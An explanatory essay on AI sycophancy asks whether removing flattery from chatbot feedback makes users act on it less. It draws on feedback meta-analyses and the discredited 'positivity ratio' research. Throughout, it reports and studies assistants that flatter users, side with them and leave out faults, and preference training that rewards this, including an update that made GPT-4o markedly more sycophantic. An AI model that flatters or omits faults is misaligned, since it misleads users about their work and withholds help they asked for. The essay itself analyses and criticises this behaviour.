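# Does removing flattery from AI feedback reduce whether users act on it?

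## What flattery is and what it means to act on feedback

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, through praise, agreement or a one-sided choice of what to mention. The assistants discussed here are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. People ask them for feedback on essays, emails, business plans and family quarrels. Cheng (2025) found that assistants side with users more than other people do, and developers are trying to train this tendency out of them. The worry is that users may ignore the plainer feedback, so that a more honest assistant would change less of what they do.

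In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people wrote an email to customer service about receiving a different, cheaper pair of headphones than the one they had ordered. They wrote it unaided, got comments on it from one of four versions of a chatbot, and revised it themselves. A woman given this task might write five angry sentences that leave out the order number, the model she paid for, and whether she wants a refund or an exchange. One assistant might reply that the email is excellent, firm and clear, and that the shop will have to act. Another might reply that the order number is missing, that a clerk could not tell which headphones she bought, and that she hasn't asked for anything.

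### The parts of sycophancy

The two replies differ in several respects, and a developer could change any one of these without the others, so calling one reply flattering and the other honest doesn't fully describe the difference.

Flattery is praise that the work or the person does not warrant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, turn that into arithmetic. They score the quality of what the user contributed, V, and the quality one would expect from that user, E, both between 0 and 1. The praise that the occasion warrants, W, rises with the gap V − E, up to a ceiling. If the reply contains an amount of praise P, the excess is

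max(0, P − W).

A "well done" for five grammatical sentences may be earned praise for a beginner in English but flattery for an office manager. Removing flattery is therefore a different intervention from removing praise. The formula counts only excess praise, so an assistant that never praised anyone, however good the work, would get a perfect score. A developer who watched only this score could remove earned praise too without noticing.

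An assistant can agree with a user only if the user has a view. Suppose the woman explains that she left out the order number because the shop can look it up. An assistant can tell her she is right without praising her, or tell her that she writes beautifully but is wrong about the order number. Agreement and praise are also separable inside the models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's internal activity over responses with effusive praise, did the same for responses without it, and took the difference. When they added multiples of that difference back in while the model was answering, praise increased but agreement with false claims hardly changed. Doing the same for agreement left praise roughly unchanged. Their main tests used sums and simple facts, but the separation also held in free-form conversation.

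A one-sided choice of points is harder to catch, because every sentence in it can be true. The feedback can say that the greeting is polite, the spelling is clean and the customer is clearly unhappy, but never mention the missing order number. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts this selective omission of faults as a form of flattery. It seems better to keep omission and flattery apart, since they need different repairs. Under the scoring guide of *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, graders imagine the response without the offending words. If removing a mild compliment leaves the verdict unchanged, the lapse is minor and scores 2 on a scale where 4 is worst. A slanted verdict or a concealed fact scores 3 or more. Deleting words would not help the woman with the headphones, because her feedback needs an added sentence about the order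 number.

It is doubtful whether a warm tone counts as flattery. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) define a reply as sycophantic only if it moves towards something the user believes or wants and loses accuracy or a needed correction by doing so. Politeness and warmth alone do not qualify. For example, an AI might respond to a draft refund request with "How annoying, let's get your money back. The shop will need the order number, the model, and a line saying what you want." This reply is very warm, but it is not sycophantic under their definition because it still points out everything missing from the draft.

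Other researchers mostly make the same distinction. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while implicit ways of pleasing the person, such as a deferential tone, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. When the behaviour concerned the user's opinions, the researchers rated implicit methods, such as selective information, about as sycophantic as open agreement (1.20 and 1.13).

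Users also like some parts of flattery more than others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating assistants, excitement is associated with a good opinion of the assistant, but obsequiousness is not.

Naveed and Fain told their "objective" assistant to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise. They told the most sycophantic one to be warm and never say that the user was wrong. Praise, agreement and tone all changed together, so, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge, a difference between the groups could come from the agreement, the manner, or both. By contrast, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares assistants that have identical instructions on tone and differ only in how they respond to the user's views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rates agreement and flattery on separate nine-point scales, so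 a reader can at least see which of them an instruction changed.

Most researchers attribute AI flattery to preference training. Usually, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant until its responses score higher with that model. The judgments can also come from users' thumbs-up clicks or from another AI applying a written rubric. None of these methods requires anyone to check whether the feedback improved the user's work. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The company's explanation, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The bias in human choices may be slight, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined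 three datasets of human preferences. The preferred response was more often the more validating one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement anyway.

### From feedback to benefit

Four things have to happen for feedback to help the woman. She has to keep using the assistant, the assistant has to mention the fault, she has to act on what it mentions, and acting on it has to help. The third step is called uptake, and it can mean revising, correcting or changing a decision. Uptake doesn't always help, since she might soften the email so much that the request for a refund disappears again.

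The share of faults that users fix is the share the assistant mentions multiplied by the share of those that users act on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering assistant mentions 30% of the faults in a draft and users act on 80% of those. A plainer assistant replaces it and mentions 90%, but users feel stung and act on only 40%. Uptake per comment has halved, yet users now fix 36% of their faults (0.9 × 0.4) instead of 24% (0.3 × 0.8). If a third of users then abandon the plain assistant and get no feedback from anyone, the figure across all users drops back to 24%. So neither a fall in uptake, even a steep one, nor a rise in the number of faults the assistant points out is enough to settle whether people are worse off.

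Each common measure covers one part of this chain. Satisfaction, like trust or a thumbs-up, is an approval rating. It is only indirect evidence of whether people will keep using the assistant, since people do go back to tools that irritate them, and it provides no information about the draft. Stated intention ("I would change this") comes just before uptake, but people do not always make the changes they intend to make.

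Edits are a direct, or nearly direct, measure of whether people act on feedback. Naveed and Fain counted the words people added between the first and final drafts, and computed an edit distance, which is roughly how much one text must change to become the other. Their chatbot was instructed not to rewrite the email, so people made all the changes themselves. But a count of edits doesn't distinguish adding the order number from adding another angry sentence. To do that, someone has to match each edit to the comment that prompted it.

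The quality of the result comes closest to measuring benefit. In the same experiment, a language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant the writer had used or whether the draft was a first or a final one. But a final grade reflects several steps at once. If it doesn't improve, the assistant may have missed the fault, the writer may have ignored the comment, or the comment may have been bad advice. Participants also had to ask for feedback at least twice before they could submit. That is sensible for studying revision, but it means the experiment could not measure how often people would read one blunt reply and send the email unchanged. None of these measures records whether the assistant mentions the fault at all, which can only be checked by reading the replies.

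### Two hypotheses about praise

Suppose we keep the list of faults word for word and remove only the praise around it. Does the woman revise more or less?

Under what may be called the buffer hypothesis, she revises less when the praise is removed. Criticism of one's work can feel like a judgement on one's ability or worth, a feeling called self-threat. Deciding that the assistant has missed the point, or closing the window, is an easier way to relieve that feeling than revising. Praise placed before the criticism, called a positive buffer, is supposed to make the criticism hurt less and leave her free to attend to the order number. Praise may also work through confidence. Du and colleagues note that it can raise self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do the task, in the short term, and people who think they can fix an email are presumably more likely to try.

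The all-clear hypothesis predicts the opposite, that removing praise should increase uptake. People read feedback partly to find out whether they still have work to do. If a reply opens with "excellent, firm and clear", they may conclude that they don't before they reach the point about the order number, and whatever follows looks optional. Revising takes effort, and praise gives them a respectable reason to stop. Without it, they have only the faults to respond to. Du and colleagues also say that, over time, uncritical praise can make people overconfident, and that overconfident people overlook their mistakes.

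The buffer and all-clear hypotheses are both plausible, and each may be right about a different kind of praise. The buffer hypothesis is that the user takes praise as goodwill, while the all-clear hypothesis is that she takes it as a judgement of how good her work is. "You have been very patient with this shop" is mostly an expression of goodwill, and "this is a strong email" is mostly a judgement of the work. An assistant could drop the inflated judgements and keep the warm tone. If each hypothesis is right about its own kind of praise, that change would make users act on the feedback more often, while removing all kindness might make them act on it less.

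The praise may also have very little effect. When measuring excess praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the interactions that warranted the least praise with those that warranted the most. By their scoring, the warranted amount grew nearly 200-fold, while the amount GPT-5.4 gave grew a little over fourfold. Praise that depends so little on what is warranted is poor evidence about the email. A user who had noticed this might skip over the praise, though how many users notice is a separate question.

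### Random assignment and effect size

Comparing people who like blunt assistants with people who avoid them would not show which of these hypotheses is right, because those who seek out blunt comments may be more likely to revise anyway. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives which feedback. Any differences between the groups beforehand are then due to chance, and they tend to be smaller in larger groups. The email experiment randomly assigned people to four versions of the chatbot and had complete records for 198 of them, or about fifty per version. The versions used the same underlying model and differed only in their written instructions.

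To compare results across experiments that use different scales, researchers convert them to an effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically stray from their group's average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation.

If email grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and people who got plain feedback average 0.4 points more than people who got praise, then d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group. With a d of 0.2, that falls to about 58%, and with no difference between the groups it would be 50%.

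Small experiments often miss small effects. Researchers normally call a difference statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. By that standard, an experiment with fifty people in each of two groups would miss a true effect of 0.2 about five times out of six. A finding of "no significant difference" from an experiment that small therefore does not rule out a small effect in either direction.

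## What meta-analyses say about praise and criticism

Psychologists have run experiments on feedback for more than a century. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such experiments. The analyst collects experiments that meet fixed criteria, converts each result to an effect size, and averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The analyst then measures how much they vary around the average and checks whether some feature of the experiments, called a moderator, explains the variation.

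The weighting can change the answer a good deal. Each effect size dᵢ has a variance vᵢ, which is larger for smaller experiments, and the average is

average d = Σ(dᵢ / vᵢ) / Σ(1 / vᵢ).

In an invented example, one experiment has 25 people in each group, a d of 0.8 and a variance of about 0.08. Another has 200 people in each group, a d of 0.1 and a variance of about 0.01. Their weighted average is 0.18, close to the result of the larger experiment. This is a fixed-effect average, which assumes that both experiments measure the same true effect and differ only by chance. A random-effects average allows the true effect to vary between settings by adding the variance between settings to each experiment's own variance. If that extra variance is 0.1, the weights become more equal and the average rises to 0.37. The random-effects average is usually more believable for feedback experiments because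 their tasks and wording differ so much.

### Effects on performance

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Each effect size compared people who received information about their performance with people who did not. Feedback helped on average, with a d of 0.41, meaning the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of those without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who got feedback did worse.

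Kluger and DeNisi found that sampling error could not explain the result, although some experiments would come out negative by chance even if feedback always helped. The effects vary very widely. If they followed a bell curve around 0.41, their standard deviation would have to be about 0.95, more than twice the average, for a third of them to fall below zero. Many people must also appear in more than one comparison, because *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) reports that the comparisons came from 131 studies with just over 12,000 participants.

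Kluger and DeNisi tested whether the scatter could be explained by praise helping and criticism hurting. They found no evidence that, on average, news of success and news of failure had different effects on performance. This counts against the worry that people will generally ignore bad news from honest assistants, since negative feedback should then have improved performance less than positive feedback did. Criticism may still help in some circumstances and harm in others, because an average difference of zero can hide such variation. Whether feedback is negative is also separate from its tone. "Four of your ten answers are right" is negative feedback, but it isn't cold or insulting.

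Kluger and DeNisi report in *Feedback Interventions* (1998) that feedback containing praise improved performance less than feedback with no cues that draw attention to the self. The same was true of destructive criticism. In *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), Fong, Patall and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.09 for praise about the task in the 1996 data, less than a quarter of the overall average. Since the comparison was with people who got no feedback, this means that people who got feedback with praise did hardly better than people who got none, not that praise made anyone's work worse.

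Most of these experiments measured how well people performed after feedback, which, like the final grades in the email experiment, depends on more than whether they acted on it. The negative third of results therefore doesn't mean that a third of people ignored their feedback. A single score can also combine opposite changes. Kluger and DeNisi describe an experiment by Kairi in which people saw three lights and had to touch the one farthest from the other two. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hand to the light faster but took slightly longer to start moving, though the delay was not statistically significant. Feedback might likewise make a writer edit more but choose her edits less carefully.

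Psychologists overlooked the harmful effects of feedback for decades, which Kluger and DeNisi blame partly on an influential 1956 review by R. B. Ammons. Ammons inferred that feedback improves people's performance from the fact that they often like receiving it. He also passed over results that didn't fit, including those for a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. The device improved learning in most cases but worsened the learning of Russian vocabulary. Developers make the same mistake as Ammons when they treat a user's thumbs-up as a sign that a comment helped.

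### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory, which they called preliminary, to explain why feedback so often makes performance worse. The theory assumes that people compare feedback with a goal or standard and act to close any gap between them. Suppose the woman with the wrong headphones wants to write an email that a clerk can act on. If a comment points out that the order number is missing, she sees a gap and can close it by adding the number. But her attention is limited, and only the gaps she attends to affect what she does. Feedback changes what she attends to, so it can make her work worse as well as better.

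Kluger and DeNisi sort what a person receiving feedback might think about into three levels. At the lowest level, she thinks about how to do the task, such as where to put the order number in an email. At the middle level, she thinks about the task as a whole and how hard to work on it. At the top level, she thinks about herself, and perhaps about whether she is any good at writing. Their central prediction is that feedback becomes less effective as it moves her attention up the levels, from the task towards herself.

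There are two reasons to expect this. Thinking about herself takes up mental capacity that the task needs and brings on emotions that interfere with it. She may also put some of her effort into a different goal, such as restoring a good opinion of herself. If an assistant tells her that she writes like a child, she might spend ten minutes putting longer words into the email to prove that she doesn't, without adding the missing order number.

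Praise of the person can have the same result. "You are a wonderful writer" is pleasant to read, but it draws her attention to what sort of writer she is and contains nothing about the headphones. So blame and praise of the person should both weaken feedback. This would also explain why whether feedback was positive or negative did not predict performance, since the effect would depend on whether the feedback is about the email or about her.

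The theory fits the low figures for praise and destructive criticism, but those figures are indirect evidence for it, because Kluger and DeNisi used the kind of feedback people received to infer where their attention went. The theory also has a gap that matters for uptake. People want to reduce the discrepancy they perceive, but the woman could do that by revising or by dismissing the comment, and the premises set out here don't determine which she will do.

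Kluger and DeNisi also suggested that valence has no simple effect because people respond in two ways at once to a gap between the feedback and the standard. The first response depends only on the size of the gap. The further the feedback is from the standard, in either direction, the more aroused people become and the more they think about the task. The second depends on direction. The further people are above the standard, the better they feel and the more they think about other things. For example, a woman who hears that her email is far better than it needs to be feels good and starts thinking about dinner. Both findings come from Kluger's own research, and the second is close to the all-clear hypothesis, on which praise leads people to conclude that they have nothing left to do.

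Kluger and DeNisi also found that feedback helped more when the task was familiar or objectively simple. They point out that the people who probably need feedback most therefore gain least from the usual kinds. They suggest that on simple tasks, attention to the self may even improve performance, much as people do easy things better in front of an audience. A reply that is partly about the user might therefore do no harm to an office worker who writes complaints every week, but might harm someone drafting a first business plan. That is an extrapolation, and Kluger and DeNisi admitted that they had no theory that successfully distinguished types of task. Van Dijk and Kluger (2011) later examined task type as a moderator of how positive and negative feedback affect motivation and performance.

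They advised combining feedback with a goal, because their analysis and other reviews had found that goal-setting increased the effect of feedback. Before commenting, an assistant could ask the woman whether she wants a refund or an exchange. Its comments could then refer to that goal instead of to her.

### Effects on motivation

Even if criticism doesn't reduce performance on average, it might make people less willing to continue. Fong and colleagues pooled 78 studies from 1972 to 2016 to examine how criticism affects intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Some studies asked people how much they had enjoyed a task or whether they would do it again, and others timed how long people kept going when they were free to stop.

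All 78 were laboratory studies with bogus feedback. Experimenters randomly assigned people to hear that they had done well or badly. The positive feedback was therefore quite similar to flattery, since people who did poorly were as likely to receive it as people who did well. The criticism was also often false, so these studies can't show whether acting on criticism would have helped.

Fong and colleagues compared negative feedback with neutral or no feedback, and separately with positive feedback. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for small samples. A minus sign means the people who received negative feedback scored lower. The averages below are from the random-effects calculation.

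| Negative feedback compared with | Intrinsic motivation | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or no feedback | −0.06 (45 samples) | −0.51 (8 samples) |
| Positive feedback | −0.36 (100 samples) | −1.00 (36 samples) |

The first figure for motivation is not significantly different from zero. On average, people who were told they had done badly were about as interested in the task as people who got no feedback, but clearly less interested than people who were praised. Subtracting one average from the other suggests that most of this difference, about 0.30 of the 0.36, comes from praise raising interest rather than criticism lowering it. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from largely different experiments.

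A few studies measured motivation both before and after the feedback, and their results are less reassuring. In eight samples comparing criticism with praise, motivation fell by 0.40 after criticism and rose by 0.41 after praise. In seven samples comparing criticism with neutral or no feedback, it fell by 0.44 after criticism and hardly changed after neutral or no feedback. Fong and colleagues warn that these samples may not be representative, but the samples still provide the most direct evidence in the meta-analysis that criticism itself demotivates.

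The comparison with praise is the relevant one for an assistant that has been flattering its users. A developer who replaces unearned praise with a plain list of faults should expect users to enjoy the work somewhat less and to think much less of their own ability. A drop of a full standard deviation in perceived competence is large, though it partly confirms that people believed what the experimenter told them. Some of that drop would be a correction if their earlier opinion rested on flattery. Enjoyment matters less for some tasks, such as writing to customer service, but a novelist who loses interest in her novel may stop writing it.

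Effects also vary widely around these averages. For criticism compared with neutral or no feedback, Fong and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.32 and 1.20. The effect also differed by how the criticism was delivered, which bears directly on chatbots. The average effect on motivation was 0.01 in the 37 samples where someone delivered the criticism in person, and −0.49 in the eight where it came on paper, by computer or by some other medium. This difference was significant under both methods of averaging. Fong and colleagues had expected the opposite, since criticism in front of another person is more embarrassing, and they suggest that a person's presence may convey care. However, eight samples is few, and when criticism was compared with praise, the average effect was about the same in person (−0.36) as otherwise (−0.39).

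Telling people how to improve made a larger difference. In an experiment by Richards, people searched a grid of letters for hidden words, and the experimenter told them they had missed eight. Some were also advised to look for words running diagonally upwards, which searchers often overlook. Across seven samples that compared criticism with and without such instruction, adding it raised motivation by 0.95. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, started at 0.33. Results from four samples also favoured wise feedback, which is criticism given with a statement of high standards and an assurance that the person can meet them.

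The evidence on adding praise to criticism is much weaker. Only three samples compared such a mixture with neutral or no feedback. The fixed-effect average was 0.54, which would support the buffer hypothesis that praise leaves people freer to attend to criticism. But the random-effects average was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −1.36 to 1.57, so adding praise could help a lot, hurt a lot or make no difference. The meta-analysis that comes closest to testing the buffer hypothesis is therefore inconclusive, and it measured interest in the task, not whether people corrected faults.

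### Information or attention

A larger, more recent meta-analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues suggests a different reason why praise does so little for performance. They pooled 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education, with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, but some of the values were implausible. An earlier meta-analyst had reported an effect of almost 12 standard deviations for one study that used music as a reward, and they could not reproduce her calculation. Removing the 35 most extreme effects lowered the average to 0.48.

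They then sorted the studies by type of feedback. Rewards and punishments, which convey little more than that someone is pleased or displeased, had an average effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which typically shows whether an answer is right and gives the correct one, averaged 0.46. What they call high-information feedback, which adds to corrective feedback by helping learners monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation as they work, averaged 0.99. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback is more effective the more information it contains, and that students benefit when they understand why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

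The ranking of the three types of feedback is more credible than the exact differences between them, and the 0.99 deserves some caution. It is an average of 42 effects that still vary widely. More importantly, no one randomly assigned the studies to a type of feedback. Researchers who give pupils detailed guidance may also choose different tasks, work with smaller groups or run the programme for longer, and any of these could raise the average. Studies with a control group also averaged 0.42, against 0.63 for those that only compared the same people before and after, and dissertations averaged 0.36, against 0.49 for journal articles.

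The average effect of feedback on motivation was 0.33, and 21% of the effects were negative. Of the interventions that produced those negative effects, 86% were rewards or punishments that contained little information. Wisniewski and colleagues infer that uninformative feedback, rather than feedback in general, has little or no benefit for motivation.

Praise may do little for performance because it draws people's attention to themselves, according to feedback intervention theory, or simply because it contains little information. If praise is a distraction, users should make better use of an assistant's list of faults when a developer removes the praise and leaves the list unchanged. If praise is merely uninformative, removing it should change very little, and the developer would do better to improve the comments. For example, "Your email is unclear" is honest, but "put the order number in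 the first line, so the clerk can find the purchase" is more useful.

The pooled experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, because studies of feedback with and without praise usually differed in many other ways. They are also old. The median study in the meta-analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues dates from 1985, and none of the three meta-analyses includes an experiment that varied how much an AI flattered people. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that does include AI feedback, and it covers performance, perceptions of the feedback and attitudes to learning. But it compares AI feedback with feedback from people, and differences between the two could come from many things other than the amount of praise.

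## Whether there is a right ratio of praise to criticism

Managers and teachers often learn that they should give about five positive comments for every negative one. If that rule were sound, cutting an assistant's praise while leaving its criticism alone might push its feedback below the ratio at which people do well.

The workplace version of the rule comes from a 2004 study of 60 management teams at a large information-processing company. The consultant Marcial Losada and the academic Emily Heaphy reported that members of the best-performing teams made 5.6 positive comments to one another for every negative one. The middle group averaged 1.9 and the worst 0.36, or nearly three negative comments for every positive one. Zenger and Folkman (2013) cited these figures in a Harvard Business Review article, *The Ideal Praise to Criticism Ratio*, and urged leaders to move their teams towards 5.6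 to 1. They also cited John Gottman's research on marriage, which found about five positive comments per negative one in couples who stayed together and 0.77 in couples who divorced.

### The threshold of 2.9013

In 2005 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and Losada made a much stronger claim, that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346 and languish when it is outside that range. They applied the same lower threshold to individuals, couples and groups of any size.

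They derived it from three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = −bZ + XY

X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature differences. The constants σ, b and r describe the fluid and its flow, and a larger r means a stronger tendency to circulate. With the usual values of σ = 10 and b = 8/3, steady circulation becomes unstable once r exceeds about 24.74, and the motion becomes chaotic.

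Losada gave these equations new labels. Z became a team's "emotional space", which he defined as its ratio of positivity to negativity, and X and Y became two other features of its conversation. For r he used the number of statistically significant links between members' patterns of speech. Only the best teams had enough links to fall in the chaotic range, and Fredrickson and Losada equated chaos with flourishing. Losada and Heaphy had already connected the number of links, c, to the ratio of positive to negative comments, P/N:

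P/N = (c − 16 − 1) / (8/3)

The 16 is the value at which their simulation started. Setting c to 24.7368, where chaos begins, gives 2.9013.

| Teams | Average number of links | Observed ratio | Ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 32 | 5.614 | 5.625 |
| Middle | 22 | 1.855 | 1.875 |
| Worst | 18 | 0.363 | 0.375 |

The last two columns agree closely, but Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, showed that the derivation has no foundation. Equations of this kind require quantities that change smoothly, without randomness, and at a rate that depends only on their current values. Losada published no measurements of X, Y or Z over time, and a team that obeyed the equations would have no memory of what its members had said a minute earlier. He also gave no good reason for choosing these equations over others. By his own definition of Z, the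 ratio in the best teams should have swung between about 10 and 50 during a meeting, but its observed average was 5.6. Brown and colleagues suspect that the subtraction and scaling in the later formula served only to make the model's output resemble the data.

Even someone who accepted the equations would have no reason to believe in the 2.9013 threshold, because it depends on arbitrary constants. Saltzman chose one of them, σ = 10, in 1962 as a convenient illustration. With σ = 16, the equations produce a very similar pattern of chaos, but the threshold becomes 4.17. Another constant, the starting value of 16, has no bearing on the long-run behaviour that the formula is supposed to describe.

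The formula also fails for some group sizes. Brown and colleagues infer that a link runs from one member to another, so a team of eight can have at most 56 links. On that reading, a couple can have at most two, for which the formula gives a meaningless ratio of −5.6.

*American Psychologist*, which had published the 2005 paper, withdrew the mathematical modelling, including both critical ratios, but did not retract the whole paper. Retraction Watch described the paper as partially withdrawn in *Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn*.

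Losada declined to respond to the critique. Fredrickson (2013), in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, maintained that "higher is better, within bounds" but did not defend the mathematics. Her evidence includes two samples of students who reported their emotions daily for 28 days. Students with flourishing mental health averaged 3.2 and 3.4 positive emotions for each negative one, while the others averaged 2.3 and 2.1. These averages could differ even without a threshold between them.

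Fredrickson also argues that too much positivity does harm. She cites a study of 595 Portuguese retail employees in which creativity, as rated by supervisors, peaked at a ratio of 3.6 positive emotions to 1 negative. In *Physics envy in psychology*, Sokal (2015) plotted the same results against positive emotions as a share of all emotions, and the curve became almost a straight line. A ratio exaggerates differences at the top of the scale. Going from 1:1 to 2:1 raises the positive share from 50% to 67%, while going from 5:1 to 6:1 raises it only from 83% to 86%. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) reviewed Fredrickson's evidence and concluded that it didn't support a tipping point and only weakly supported any curve.

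These studies also measure what people feel over weeks, or in their lives generally. A person could have a high ratio of positive emotions while getting blunt comments on her emails, so even if there were a real threshold for emotions, a developer could not use it to decide how much an assistant should praise.

### The team data without the mathematics

The equations' failure doesn't by itself discredit the team ratios, which came from listening to meetings. In the 1990s Losada ran a laboratory at EDS, a computer-services company, where observers behind one-way mirrors coded what teams of eight said to one another in meetings. By Fredrickson's later account, the meetings lasted an hour. If the figures are right, the best teams' ratio was about fifteen times that of the worst.

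However, the observers were counting positive and negative remarks, not praise and criticism of anyone's work. Zenger and Folkman give "I agree with that" and "That's a terrific idea" as examples of positive comments, and "I don't agree with you" and "We shouldn't even consider doing that" as negative ones. Sarcasm also counted as negative. The ratio therefore mixes agreement with praise, although an AI assistant can vary the two separately. Brown and colleagues also could not tell from Losada's account whether observers coded every remark as positive or negative, or only some of them, and Losada did not discuss how being watched might have changed what people said.

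The ranking of the teams raises another problem. It combined business results, customer satisfaction and 360-degree ratings, in which the people around a manager assess his or her performance. Colleagues who get on well will probably agree more in meetings and may also rate one another more highly, so good relations could explain part of the link between positive talk and performance.

Success can also produce praise. According to *Positive Communication*, a chapter of Kim Cameron's management book *Positive Leadership*, the teams were doing their annual planning, problem-solving and budgeting. A team with rising sales has more to agree about in a budget meeting than one that has to discuss why it is losing customers. A researcher writing for Social Science Space suggests that even within a single meeting, positive remarks may be more likely towards the end, after people have offered good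 ideas. Gottman's research on marriages has the same problem, because happy couples have more pleasant things to say to each other.

Zenger and Folkman's own data could easily be used to support the opposite lesson, that criticism is very effective. Among the leaders in their database with the lowest ratings, who had also received the most negative comments, three-quarters of those who tried to improve rose by an average of 33 percentile points in a year. The criticism may not have caused this gain, because people who score very badly once tend to score better the next time anyway, and Zenger and Folkman counted only those who made an effort. They say that these leaders simply had the most room to grow.

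Even if the best teams did average a ratio of 5.6, that wouldn't make 5.6 the ideal, because nobody assigned teams to different ratios to see whether 3 or 10 worked better. The figures may also be unreliable. Retraction Watch reported in *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern* that the journal had issued an expression of concern about the 2004 paper, a notice that warns readers about a paper without retracting it. Zenger and Folkman later added a note to their article saying that the data were incorrect and that they had stopped citing the study, though they still believe that leaders should give more positive than negative feedback.

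### Praise and reprimands in classrooms

Teachers have their own versions of the rule, usually between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1. *Teachers and school administrators’ experiences with professional development feedback* cites both ratios as long-standing recommendations, but the Greek teachers it covers corrected behaviour about seven times for each time they gave praise.

The largest test is Caldarella, Larsen and colleagues' *Effects of teachers’ praise-to-reprimand ratios on elementary students’ on-task behaviour* (2020). Over three years, observers visited 151 classrooms with 2,536 pupils in 19 American elementary schools. During each 20-minute visit, they counted the teacher's praise and reprimands, and every 30 seconds they recorded which groups of pupils were on task, meaning working or paying attention. A group counted as off task if any pupil in it was.

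Caldarella and colleagues expressed the ratio as praise divided by praise plus reprimands, so 0.5 means equal numbers and 0.75 means 3 to 1. Classrooms with a larger share of praise had more pupils on task, with a correlation of 0.52. Their statistical model predicted that on-task behaviour would be about 29 percentage points higher with nearly all praise than with nearly all reprimands. That estimate is hard to interpret because the model also held the numbers of praise statements and reprimands constant, and a teacher can't change the ratio without changing at least one of them.

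Caldarella and colleagues found no threshold. If behaviour improved sharply at 3 to 1, the line relating it to praise should be flat up to that point and then steep. They tested for a bend by adding a squared term to their model, and it was not statistically significant. This is a fairly crude test for a sudden jump, and they acknowledge that a larger and more varied sample might reveal a threshold. Ratios of 3 to 1 or more also occurred only with the help of a classroom programme, so the study provides little evidence about high ratios in ordinary teaching.

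The direction of cause is even less certain here than in the business teams. Researchers randomly assigned teachers to use the programme or not, but they didn't assign a ratio of praise to reprimands, and the programme also included team points, rewards and lessons in social skills. A reprimand was by definition a response to misbehaviour, so a teacher whose class behaves well has less to reprimand and more to praise. Some of the correlation would therefore exist even if praise had no effect on pupils.

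Smaller studies that Caldarella and colleagues review don't establish a right ratio either. In one, a social-skills programme raised on-task behaviour from 71% to 87%, while the ratio of praise to criticism rose only from 0.9 to 1.2. In another, which followed 216 pupils with emotional and behavioural disorders, teachers who monitored their own praise raised their ratio from about 2 to about 6. Their pupils gave more correct answers at first, but the gain did not last even though the ratio stayed at 6.

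A 1985 experiment by Pfiffner and colleagues is more informative about cause, because the researchers changed the feedback themselves. They tested eight children with behaviour problems under three conditions. The children were on task most when they got both praise and reprimands, at a ratio of roughly 3.5 to 1, and least when they got only ordinary praise. Adding special activities and other rewards to the praise made up most of the difference. The sample was very small, and the condition with reprimands also included loss of privileges, but the result suggests that removing criticism can make behaviour worse even when the praise continues.

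All of this research concerns behavior in class, not the quality of work. Observers in the 151 classrooms did not count it as praise when a teacher merely acknowledged a correct answer, or as a reprimand when a teacher said "No, that's not it." By the same rules, most of what an AI assistant says about a draft would count as neither.

### Why a ratio is a poor target for an assistant

Suppose a developer told an assistant to make five positive comments for each negative one anyway, and the woman with the wrong headphones asked it about her email. Her draft leaves out three details and has perhaps two merits, a polite greeting and clean spelling. An honest reply would make two positive comments and three negative ones.

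To reach 5 to 1 and still mention every fault, the assistant would have to find 13 more compliments for a five-sentence email. If it mentioned only the order number, it would need three more. If it mentioned no faults, it would need no extra praise, and it would score a perfect 1 on the scale that Caldarella and colleagues used. The assistant can therefore meet the target by flattering the user, leaving out faults, or doing some of each. The ratio can rise honestly only if the user improves the draft.

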